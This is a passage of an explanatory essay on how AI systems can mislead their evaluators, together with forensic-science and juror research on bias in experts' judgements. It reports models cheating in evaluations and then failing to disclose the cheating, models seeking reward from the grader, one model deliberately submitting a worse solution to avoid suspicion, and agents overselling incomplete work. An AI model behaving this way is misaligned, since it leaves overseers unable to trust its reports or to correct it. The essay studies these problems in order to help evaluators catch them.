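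Graders spent the full three minutes on answers from both versions in the reading task, and slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of graders, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people did not drive the result. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming, which had only ten graders. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

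These findings apply to hurried grading. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the correct answers on QuALITY, so careful readers can evidently get these questions right. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the graders' expertise. A specialist with an afternoon to work would presumably do better, but an evaluator with hundreds of long agent runs to mark doesn't have that much time for each. Developers who spot-check their model's answers to see whether training has helped are human graders too, and may see an improvement that is not there.

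Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, did not help either. One from earlier research had recognised flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but a similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. So a detector that catches planted deception may still miss misleading behaviour learned in ordinary training.

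### Models that aim at the grader

A model can learn habits that make its answers convincing without inferring that someone is grading it. The experiments with human graders could not show whether a model was doing this or inferring what its grader wanted and supplying it. The difference matters to evaluators because a model that infers what its grader wants could adapt to a new grader it had not encountered in training.

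In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking, which they define as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To change that belief, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task above all, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The two copies should then behave differently, and the direction of the difference shows whether the model follows the preferences of the grader or of its developer.

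Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would have taken far fewer resources, but models tend to recognize that setup as artificial. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. The researchers also had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because when early trials changed only one party's preferences, the models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. With these conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom each model served in a check on three models trained to please a known party.

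The main subjects were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. The late version's rate before it had seen any documents was close to 87%, which suggests that the documents about completion did not create the behaviour and that the documents about honesty reduced it.

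The pattern also held for trivial programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. In a separate test, an open model trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as responsive to the grader's preferences as the original.

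None of this work measured persuasion. The grader in the documents was an automated code scorer with fixed criteria, and nobody checked whether any grader came to believe something false. Using double quotation marks because the grader rewards them deceives no one. Still, a model that does whatever it thinks its grader rewards will write reassuring reports if it thinks the grader rewards reassurance. It might instead report plainly if it believed that graders check its claims and mark down false ones. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so released models may well tailor their output to graders less strongly.

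Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. The intuition is that working out what the grader wants helps on nearly every task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind.

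This is even further from being evidence about persuasion, because the framework concerns traits in general. If its prediction is right, whether persuasion spreads should depend on how many of the training graders can be persuaded. A developer who trains on a wide mix of open-ended tasks, all graded by LLM judges, would then have more reason to worry than one who trains mainly on code with good tests.

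### The model's report as testimony

An evaluator who can't follow a long run might ask the system what it did. The reply's value as evidence depends on whether the system can accurately report what happened and whether it does.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, tested this in 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The tasks allow hacking only within set limits, and AISI counted as cheating any action that broke those limits to take a shortcut to the goal, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

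The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in some of their 475 runs each. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not cheat more often. The rates are lower bounds, because the LLM monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases. The most extreme attempt came on a task that had no solution because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

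When AISI asked the models afterwards about prohibited or suspicious actions, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* went further, saying that most models would not admit to having done anything wrong. But for an evaluator, a model that mentions what it did and calls it acceptable is a much less serious problem than one that doesn't mention it. A model that volunteers that it searched the web, and adds that it thought this was allowed, has told the evaluator what they need to know. AISI found many such cases and suggests that some may be genuine misunderstandings.

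Suppose a model cheats in 12% of runs, admits to half of those when asked, and never confesses to cheating that did not happen. An admission then proves that it cheated. If it denies cheating, the chance that it cheated is 0.06 ÷ 0.94, or about 6%. That is about half the original 12%, but still far too high for an evaluator to treat the denial as clearance. A denial would be even weaker evidence if the model denied more of its cheating, and evaluators usually don't know how often the model they are testing does so.

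The reasoning trace is also a kind of self-report, written during the run instead of afterwards. In 87% of Opus 4.7's cheating cases, the trace didn't mention the action, because that model decides when to write out its reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the trace gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. Such passages help an evaluator find cheating, but their absence is only weak evidence that a model didn't cheat.

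AISI relies on monitors and on people reading the transcripts. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in its published results. The qualification is necessary because reviewers cannot count cheating they failed to detect.

One such case almost went unnoticed in November 2026. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. The model cheated in almost none of the environments, and its cheating rate averaged about 10% across the whole set, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. The automated grader had still flagged some runs. When peralice skimmed these, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions made the flags look like mistakes caused by a bug in the grader.

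The flags were correct. Fable 5.2 had stated that its solutions used certain numbers, but the numbers in its code were slightly different, which changed what the solutions did. A reader could find the mismatch just by comparing the two, but a reader who already believes the explanation has little reason to check.

In this case the automated grader was right and the person nearly overruled it. Evaluators often ask a person to review disputed verdicts because they assume the person is more reliable, but the reviewer normally reads the model's account too. If peralice had stopped at the first impression, the mistake could also have affected later runs. A researcher who believes a grader is producing false alarms will usually adjust it to produce fewer, and it would then miss the same kind of cheating.

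This is a single incident from a couple of days' work that peralice calls very tentative, so it doesn't show how often reviewers make this mistake. The same post also suggests that good behaviour in an obvious test is little reason to trust a model elsewhere. On one task, adding a line to the prompt disclosing that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose cheating went from 57% to 53%.

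A system can also shape a reviewer's impression without describing its work. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports the company's tests of the model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A grader who saw only the submission would have found plausible work and no claims to doubt.

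### Deception, overclaiming and honest error

A false report can be deception, overclaiming or an honest error. Deception here means making a claim so that someone will believe it, despite having information that shows it is false. Overclaiming means asserting more than the system has checked, such as reporting that a program works without running it. An honest error is a false claim that fits everything the system had observed, as when a faulty tool reported success.

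The Mythos case is a very clear example of deception because the model wrote down its reason. Most cases are less clear. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied some 8,600 real programming sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one of them, an agent had to update a set of tests. It removed one that kept failing and noted this in its reasoning, but then declared the conversion of the tests complete, with a green tick, without mentioning the removal. Its reasoning shows no plan to hide anything, and adds that most of the functionality was intact. This could be deception by omission or just an overly favourable summary, and the transcript doesn't really settle which.

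Zhang uses "overselling" to mean that an agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supports, a definition that doesn't require guessing at intent. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 from Transluce's own work. These figures exclude ordinary exaggeration, because overselling counted as severe only if it was blatant and persistent, showed signs of malice or had serious consequences. They are far below the rates of false success claims that Advani found among failed customer-service runs, partly because Zhang counted all sessions, including successful ones. An LLM judge did the counting, so the figures include any errors it made. Zhang's team refined the judge's instructions by hand, taking particular care to avoid false alarms.

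A system's reports about its own actions may also be unreliable. Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that the part of a current model that talks to the user does not control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who passed on reassurances he probably believed and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. On this view, a model's apology or assurance could be sincere and still be almost useless to the evaluator.

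Yudkowsky formed this opinion mainly from using the models. It would explain why models in AISI's study failed to report their own cheating, but so would concealment or misunderstanding of the rules. Evaluators could test it by having a different model read the transcript and describe the run. If the tested model has no special knowledge of its own run, the other model should describe it about as well, and evaluators would have little reason to ask the tested model.

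The method of Højmark and colleagues suggests a way to separate some of these cases. An evaluator could take a model that makes false claims and change what it believes about the grader. If the claims disappear once the model believes that graders punish them, they were probably not honest errors, because a mistaken model would keep making them. But a model that expects strict grading may also check its work more carefully and so make fewer honest errors. Comparing how much the model checked its work under each belief would help show whether this happened.

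The cause of a false claim doesn't change the score, but it affects what the evaluator does next. An evaluator can catch many honest errors by giving the system better tools, and a developer can reduce overclaiming by no longer rewarding unsupported claims of success. Deception is a finding in its own right, and it casts doubt on the system's other reports, including those the evaluator has already accepted.

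If an evaluator asks the system an open question, such as whether the task went well, the answer is a judgement the evaluator can't check. It is better to ask which command produced the result and where its output is. An honest but mistaken system will often reveal its mistake when it answers, and a deceptive one has to name something the evaluator can check.

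## What studies of forensic examiners show about context and bias

Forensic examiners have a job much like a grader's. They judge ambiguous traces, such as a smudged fingerprint, and they often know things about the case that should not affect their judgement. In *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time. That history has no bearing on whether two prints match, just as a system's praise for its own work does not change the quality of the work.

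Researchers can keep the fingerprints fixed and change only what they tell the examiner about the case. The same design can measure how much a system persuades its graders, if the work stays fixed and only the system's self-description changes. Several of the forensic experiments tested professionals with years of practice, so they are also evidence about whether better-trained graders would resist persuasion.

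### The Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag containing detonators and sent images of it to the FBI, whose laboratory matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI watched him around the clock and arrested him on May 6. On May 19 the Spanish police identified the print as that of an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its match, released Mayfield and apologised.

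Investigators seldom learn who left a wrongly matched print. In the Brandon Mayfield case they did, so the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General could check each feature the FBI had relied on (*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, 2006).

The FBI examiner, Green, began by marking seven features in the Madrid print, places where a ridge ended or split in two. A computer then searched the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest candidates, and Mayfield's was among them. As many as ten features in his print agreed with the Madrid print in position and in the number of ridges between them. *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the review, calls this much similarity between two different people's prints extremely unusual.

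Green then began using the clear print to interpret the blurred one. He changed the type or position of five of his seven original features, each time to agree more closely with Mayfield's print. Daoud's prints later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of those five. Green also marked five features that Daoud's finger does not have, which raised the number of supposed similarities from 10 to 15. He and his unit chief counted tiny details such as pores as evidence when they matched Mayfield's, and apparently attributed those that didn't match to distortion.

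The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. A real resemblance made Green think the print was Mayfield's, that belief made him see unclear marks as further resemblances, and these strengthened the belief. According to the Inspector General, Green knew only an identification number and which finger the print came from when he declared the match, so prejudice does not explain the first mistake. Investigators could trace how his reading of the print changed only because the computer search had required him to enter his first reading. The laboratory did not ask examiners to record what they saw before comparing prints, and Green said that when comparing them, he disregarded the reading he had entered.

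A grader who reads the system's final answer before the rest of the transcript is in a similar position, since an ambiguous step looks like progress to someone who already believes the run succeeded. Mayfield's print was relevant information, and the laboratory could not withhold it because Green needed both prints to compare them. But the laboratory could have had Green record his reading before he saw Mayfield's print. A later section discusses this remedy.

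### Examiners who judged the same evidence twice

Mayfield's case is a single error, and the similarity between two men's fingerprints explains much of it. Experiments can better isolate the effect of context. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at an unspecified time in the next twelve months. A colleague then handed each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The pair was actually one that the same expert had declared a match in a real investigation in 2000.

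The experts could take as long as they liked and were told to ignore the background story. Only one called the pair a match again. Three now called it a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide.

Chance is a poor explanation for these reversals, though some might have happened without the story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who judged the same prints twice contradicted themselves about 10% of the time. At that rate, four or more of five experts would reverse themselves in about one in 2,000 experiments. However, the story was extreme, because it presented the right answer as already known.

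In a second experiment, Dror and Charlton used more ordinary information, leading six other experts to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The experts changed 17% of their own earlier judgements, as Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. *Special Abilities and Vulnerabilities in Forensic Expertise*, by Busey and Dror, reports that 8 of the 11 experts across the two experiments contradicted themselves at least once over 53 pairs of prints. Some of those contradictions came in a control condition with no misleading story. The 17% rate is modestly higher than the 10% baseline, and part of the difference may be noise because there were so few pairs. Everyday case details therefore seem to sway experts much less than the Madrid story did.

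DNA evidence has a better reputation than fingerprints, but analysts also need judgement to interpret a sample that mixes several people's DNA. They have to decide which signals are real and who they could have come from. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, used such a sample from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had accused other men as part of a plea bargain, and the law did not admit his testimony without corroboration. The original analysts concluded that they could not exclude one of the accused as a contributor, which supplied the corroboration.

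Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts at another laboratory, along with technical details such as DNA concentration but nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

The disagreement among the 17 analysts is good evidence that the judgement is subjective, since they all worked in one laboratory under the same guidelines. It is much weaker evidence of bias, because analysts were not randomly assigned to hear about the plea bargain, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that real casework makes firm conclusions hard. They also cite exercises by John Butler of NIST, in which laboratories analysed identical data without any misleading context. Their estimates of the odds of a coincidental match ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18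 × 10¹⁵, a factor of about 2.7 billion. Such disagreement shows how much room an analyst has to reach the expected answer without breaking a rule, though it is not in itself bias.

A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko found that confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes, had an influence in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines (cited in Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*). The bias is therefore unlikely to be limited to fingerprint examination. However, a count of positive studies doesn't measure the average effect, and journals tend to publish studies that find an effect over those that don't.

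### Random scores and random biographies

Police use software that compares a face from a surveillance camera with a database and returns a list of candidates, which a person then checks. This resembles an evaluation in which a human reviews an LLM judge's verdicts. Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the information shown beside each candidate affects the person checking.

The 149 participants, recruited online, did two tasks. In each, they compared a photograph of a robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. Each candidate came with a confidence score supposedly calculated by the software in one task, and with a short biography in the other. The researchers had assigned the scores and biographies at random. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the robber, from 1 to 7, and then picked one candidate or none.

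| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Confidence score 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Confidence score 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The random scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but had no effect on whom they picked. The biographies' overall effect on similarity ratings fell just short of statistical significance, but participants picked the man with past convictions about twice as often as either of the others. An evaluator who compared only the final picks would have missed the effect of the scores.

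It is not clear why the two kinds of information had such different effects. Stories may be more persuasive than numbers. But the biography task used Black faces and the score task used white ones. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart. Most participants also failed a check on whether they had read the information carefully. This may be why a perfect alibi did not protect the man in prison, since an inattentive reader might notice "prison" and miss the dates.

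Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the candidate list from a database search before giving it to real fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Curley and colleagues tested whether people who are good with faces resist such influence. Their 195 participants watched 36 short videos resembling security footage, then judged whether a face matched the person they had seen. Before some of these judgements, they read a statement that the face did or did not match. When the face did match and the statement said so, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster. Their scores on a face-recognition test made no difference to how much the statements influenced them. But only one participant scored high enough to count as exceptionally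 gifted, so the experiment can't show much about real specialists.

### Experts and the side that hires them

Context can also include who is paying. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores. The researchers call this an allegiance effect, and it reached d = 0.85.

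The statistic d measures the gap between two groups in units of the ordinary spread within them:

d = (average prosecution score − average defence score) ÷ standard deviation within the groups.

If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.85 means that the average prosecution expert gives a higher score than about 80% of defence experts. If one expert from each side assesses the same offender, the prosecution's expert will give the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if it made no difference which side hired them. This was the largest effect in the study, so it is not typical.

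Murrie and colleagues used two instruments. On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the expert rates traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R is scored mostly from recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. The allegiance effect was larger on the checklist. An expert can often defend either of two ratings for remorse, but has no such choice when scoring age from a date of birth. A slight lean in the ratings, repeated over the checklist's 20 items, noticeably changes the total. In a rubric for grading AI systems, an item about the quality of the reasoning presumably leaves more room for influence than one about whether a file exists.

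The side that hires an expert can influence the testimony they plan without significantly changing how they rate the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment by McAuliff and Arter (2016), in which 100 experts on child witnesses reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old. When the interviewer had asked few leading questions, experts planned to stress points in court that favoured the side that had approached them. They did not when the interview was plainly bad, so the effect appeared with the better evidence, despite the summary's title. In both cases, the hiring side did not significantly change experts' ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality. A grader's written justification could likewise shift while the score stays the same.

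### How one judgement feeds the next

Laboratories guard against individual error by having a second examiner verify a match. In the Mayfield case, the verifier, a retired examiner named Massey, knew that Green had already declared a match. The unit chief, Wieners, then reviewed the result and agreed. He later admitted that his high regard for both men had biased him. He also said that in his three years in charge he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications.

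The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that this procedure had swayed Massey, partly because Kenneth Moses, an outside expert appointed by the court, had made the same mistake without any pressure from FBI colleagues. But Moses also knew which answer he was checking, so although he did not work for the FBI, his check was not independent of its conclusion. By his own account, his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification" once he had found eight matching features.

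Dror distinguishes two ways such influence spreads. In a bias cascade, the same information reaches several people, as when a DNA analyst and a fingerprint examiner both hear that an eyewitness has picked out the suspect. In a bias snowball, each person's conclusion also influences the next person, so the fingerprint examiner hears about both the eyewitness's identification and the DNA result it influenced.

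A bias snowball, in which one piece of evidence influences how an examiner reads another, can make a court count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 10, and an eyewitness identification should raise them fivefold, to 1 to 2. If the court then hears a DNA result that it takes to be independent and worth another factor of ten, the odds become 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. But if the analyst reached that result only because of the identification, the odds should have stayed at 1 to 2, or 33%. Dror reports that in April 2024 a court in Oregon refused to hear that a second firearms examiner had verified a result, because the second examiner had known the first one's conclusion.

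An evaluation can go wrong in the same way when a language model summarises transcripts. If the summary repeats the system's claim of success, a grader who reads both the transcript and the summary may treat that one claim as two separate pieces of evidence. A human reviewer who then reads the transcript, the summary and the grader's verdict may treat it as three.

### Why experts miss their own bias

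People notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. An examiner can compare a colleague's conclusions with the evidence and with what other people concluded. Examiners who wonder whether they are biased themselves tend to examine their own reasons, which they find to be honest. As Dror explains, expectations affect what people notice before they start to reason, so someone in Green's position can sincerely remember seeing a ridge end.

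Examiners also get few chances to learn otherwise. Dror points out that an error in aviation can cause a crash, while courts rarely find out that they have convicted the wrong person. Before the five-expert experiment, its co-author David Charlton, who supervised a police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that examiners would stand by their earlier decisions. He urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

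Trying to ignore context seems to help little. Four of the five experts in that experiment changed their decisions even though they had been told to ignore the story, and Dror argues that deliberately trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it.

The evidence on expertise is more mixed than he suggests. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. But in a 2009 experiment with 43 fingerprint specialists and 86 medical students, the effect was stronger among the students. Context made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match, which is safer when a false match can send someone to prison. In a capability evaluation, similar caution would mean marking real successes as failures.

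### Criticisms of this research

The best-known results come from very few people. The two experiments in which fingerprint examiners re-judged their own cases had eleven participants in total, because researchers needed experts whose old case files they could obtain in secret. Larger samples are easier to recruit online, but those participants are not experts. The allegiance experiment is an exception, with 108 professionals doing paid work they believed was real.

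Whether examiners know they are being tested also matters. Busey and Dror compare an announced test to a driving test, which is a poor guide to how people drive on other days. The covert design avoids this problem, but researchers would struggle to repeat it on hundreds of people.

Null results are also common in these studies. Random scores did not change whom participants picked, and ratings of the child's accuracy did not depend on which side had done the hiring. Busey and Dror conclude from later fingerprint studies that context consistently has some effect but does not always change the decision. The effects are strongest on difficult comparisons. If the same is true of graders, their judgments of clear successes and failures are fairly safe, and the risk is mostly in long, open-ended tasks where the grader is unsure.

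Researchers also disagree about which information an examiner should have. Some argue that context makes examiners more accurate. It clearly can, since participants in Curley and colleagues' experiment did better when they were correctly told that the face matched. Stewart and Kukucka call the argument "dangerously misguided", because an examiner who reaches the right answer by relying on a confession has contributed no expertise, and the court will count the confession twice. Their objection seems right when the court hears the confession separately, but it is less convincing for information that helps an examiner read the evidence itself. Busey and Dror concede that a suspect's print can draw attention to details in the crime scene print that deserve a second look. Evaluators face the same dispute over whether graders should see reasoning traces.

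### Context that can adapt

Forensic experiments may understate how much a tested system could bias an unprotected human grader. A suspect's criminal record is the same whoever reads it, and nobody wrote it to persuade the examiner. A tested system can adapt to its graders, either through training on human approval or by inferring what its current grader wants. The comparison is uncertain, because researchers often chose unusually strong context, such as the Madrid story.

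Database searches come closer to the problem evaluators face. A search returns the prints most similar to the one from the crime scene, so if the culprit is not in the database, the examiner receives the innocent people's prints that are most likely to be mistaken for his. Kenneth Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about wrong identifications, told the Inspector General that he had come across 25 to 30 of them, all but one of which followed a computer search. Selecting for resemblance was enough to mislead examiners, even though nobody designed the search to do so. Training that selects answers for approval can similarly produce convincing mistakes.

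Lawyers also adapt by choosing their experts, and Dror describes prosecutors and defence attorneys pressing for changes to the wording of reports. Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned experts to sides, so their figures exclude any advantage a lawyer gains by picking a sympathetic expert.

Evaluators have some advantages over forensic laboratories. They can have the same run graded with different self-descriptions as often as they like, and on many tasks they can check whether the run succeeded. But they may find it harder to keep biasing information from graders. A fingerprint doesn't reveal a criminal record that a laboratory has removed from its request form, whereas a system's claims can remain in its files after an evaluator deletes its closing message.

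## How jurors judge experts whose work they cannot check

Jurors who hear a fingerprint examiner testify usually can't judge the fingerprint comparison for themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the examiner. Jurors are often in this position. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 civil trials in which 86% included expert testimony, with an average of nearly four experts per trial.

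A grader is in much the same position as a juror when a system submits a proof in an unfamiliar field or a long plan for a biology experiment. The system may have more expertise in the task than the grader, and the easiest way to understand its work is to read its own explanation.

### Two routes to persuasion

Social psychologists use a two-route account of persuasion to describe how people judge experts whose work they cannot check. On the central route, people examine the arguments and are persuaded by good ones. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials, confidence or likeability. People take the central route when they are both able and motivated to follow the argument, and otherwise rely on cues. Of the account's two main versions, the elaboration likelihood model has people using one route or the other, while the heuristic-systematic model allows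 both at once (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017, *Individual versus group decision making*).

Cooper and colleagues summarise some of the experiments behind this account. In a 1981 experiment, participants heard a case for compulsory final-year exams, attributed either to a Carnegie commission on higher education or to a local high-school class. The source swayed participants who had no stake in the matter, while those with a stake went by the quality of the arguments. In a 1991 experiment, the speaker's apparent expertise persuaded people when the message was hard to understand, but they examined the content when it was easy. Other research found that time pressure also makes people more likely to rely on cues.

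Some of these early experiments used very artificial contrasts. One made a message "complex" by putting its sentences in random order.

### Credentials and complexity

Cooper and colleagues wanted a test closer to a real trial, so they showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a fictional case. In it, a worker claimed that chemicals known as PCBs had given him cancer, and each side called one scientist to testify. The defence's scientist always had impressive credentials and spoke in technical language.

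The researchers varied the language and credentials of the worker's scientist. In the complex version he used terms such as "hepatomegaly", and in the plain version he talked about liver disease. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. His credentials were either strong (prestigious universities, 45 published articles, editor of a journal) or more modest (little-known colleges, a post at a large state university, far fewer articles).

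The mock jurors then gave individual verdicts and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness. The verdict counts below were calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

| Testimony | Credentials | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Strong | 11 of 12 | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 10 of 16 | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 9 of 14 | 53% |
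| Plain | Modest | 10 of 12 | 70% |

Strong credentials raised the estimated probability by 47 points when the testimony was complex and lowered it by 17 points when the testimony was plain, though the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. This pattern fits the two-route account, which predicts that the effect of a cue depends on whether people can follow the content.

The evidence is weaker than the experiment's reputation suggests. Cooper and colleagues report p = .001 for the difference in verdicts between the two complex conditions, but comparing 11 of 12 with 10 of 16 on the same test gives a one-sided p of about .09. The probability estimates are much stronger statistical evidence, but the jurors attended in 19 small groups and the researchers assigned whole groups to conditions, so one odd session could have affected several people's answers. The average estimate of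 96% is also surprisingly high, given that an equally qualified scientist had argued the opposite. A larger study would probably find a smaller effect.

It is also uncertain whether the jurors relied on credentials because they hadn't understood the testimony. They answered about 7 of 10 factual questions correctly, with no difference between conditions. But these questions mostly tested whether they remembered what the scientists had said, and jurors could remember a claim without being able to judge it.

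The scientist with strong credentials was far more convincing when he was hard to follow, which should worry evaluators more than the effect of credentials itself. If this carries over to graders, a system with a reputation for ability could gain by writing densely, and a grader might take difficult text as a sign of quality.

### When a cue counts against the expert

*Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) tested how an expert's pay affects mock jurors. A high fee might suggest that the expert is in demand, or that the expert will say whatever the client wants. The first experiment varied pay and credentials, and the second varied pay and how often the expert had testified before. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid and testified frequently. A third experiment found this "hired gun" effect mostly when the testimony was complex rather than simple.

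People who can't follow an argument may become too suspicious as well as too trusting. A juror has good reason to be wary of a professional witness, but being wary doesn't help the juror judge whether the science is right. Similarly, in experiments by Hwang and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a solution lower scores when it came with a claim that most people agreed with it. An evaluator who teaches graders to distrust boastful systems may only replace too much trust with too much suspicion.

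### Confidence, knowledge and clear delivery

Confidence helps an expert only up to a point. For *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009) filmed actors giving a psychologist's testimony that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. In the low-confidence version, the witness spoke hesitantly in a quivering voice. In the medium version, the witness spoke steadily and claimed to be "reasonably certain", while in the high version the witness spoke loudly and fast and claimed to be "certain". The 299 students who watched found the medium version the most credible, followed by the high and then the low.

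A system that learns from human approval might learn to use a measured tone and admit a little uncertainty because people find this trustworthy. Graders shouldn't treat either as evidence that the system checked its work.

In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 students watched real expert witnesses appear either more or less knowledgeable in similar testimony. The students rated the experts' knowledge at 40 and 36 out of 50, respectively, but the difference hardly affected their sentencing decisions or their agreement with the expert. They liked the less knowledgeable expert more. The gap between the two versions was small, though, so a plainly incompetent expert might have fared worse.

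*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025), the largest of these studies, also casts doubt on the importance of credentials. It reports three online experiments in which 1,853 people read about a murder case involving DNA from a car door. Participants rated the DNA expert as slightly more expert with a doctorate than with a bachelor's degree, but the degree had no reliable effect on their verdicts. Gittings and colleagues suggest that earlier studies combined education with prestige and experience, so education alone may not have caused the effects those studies found. The experts in the 2025 experiments also explained the evidence clearly, so participants may have had less need for credentials.

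In the third experiment, Gittings and colleagues kept the expert's evidence and conclusion the same but made the delivery either clear and confident or casual and halting. Clear delivery raised the expert's rated expertise by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale but had no significant overall effect on verdicts. In all three experiments, participants who were more satisfied with the expert's explanation were more likely to give guilty verdicts, and the researchers consider this satisfaction more important than the expert's background. But participants rated the explanation after giving their verdicts, so those already convinced of the defendant's guilt may have rated it more generously.

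The lack of an effect on verdicts is only partly reassuring for evaluators. These jurors also read testimony from eleven other witnesses, which limited how much any one expert could affect the verdict, but a grader may have little evidence besides the system's transcript.

### Noticing a flaw and using it

An expert's manner would matter less if jurors could spot bad research. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues, two scientists disagreed about PCBs and cancer, each relying on a rat study. One study was sound, but the other had no control group, gave the rats the chemical in an unrealistic way, and had not been peer reviewed. The researchers matched the two scientists' credentials and pay.

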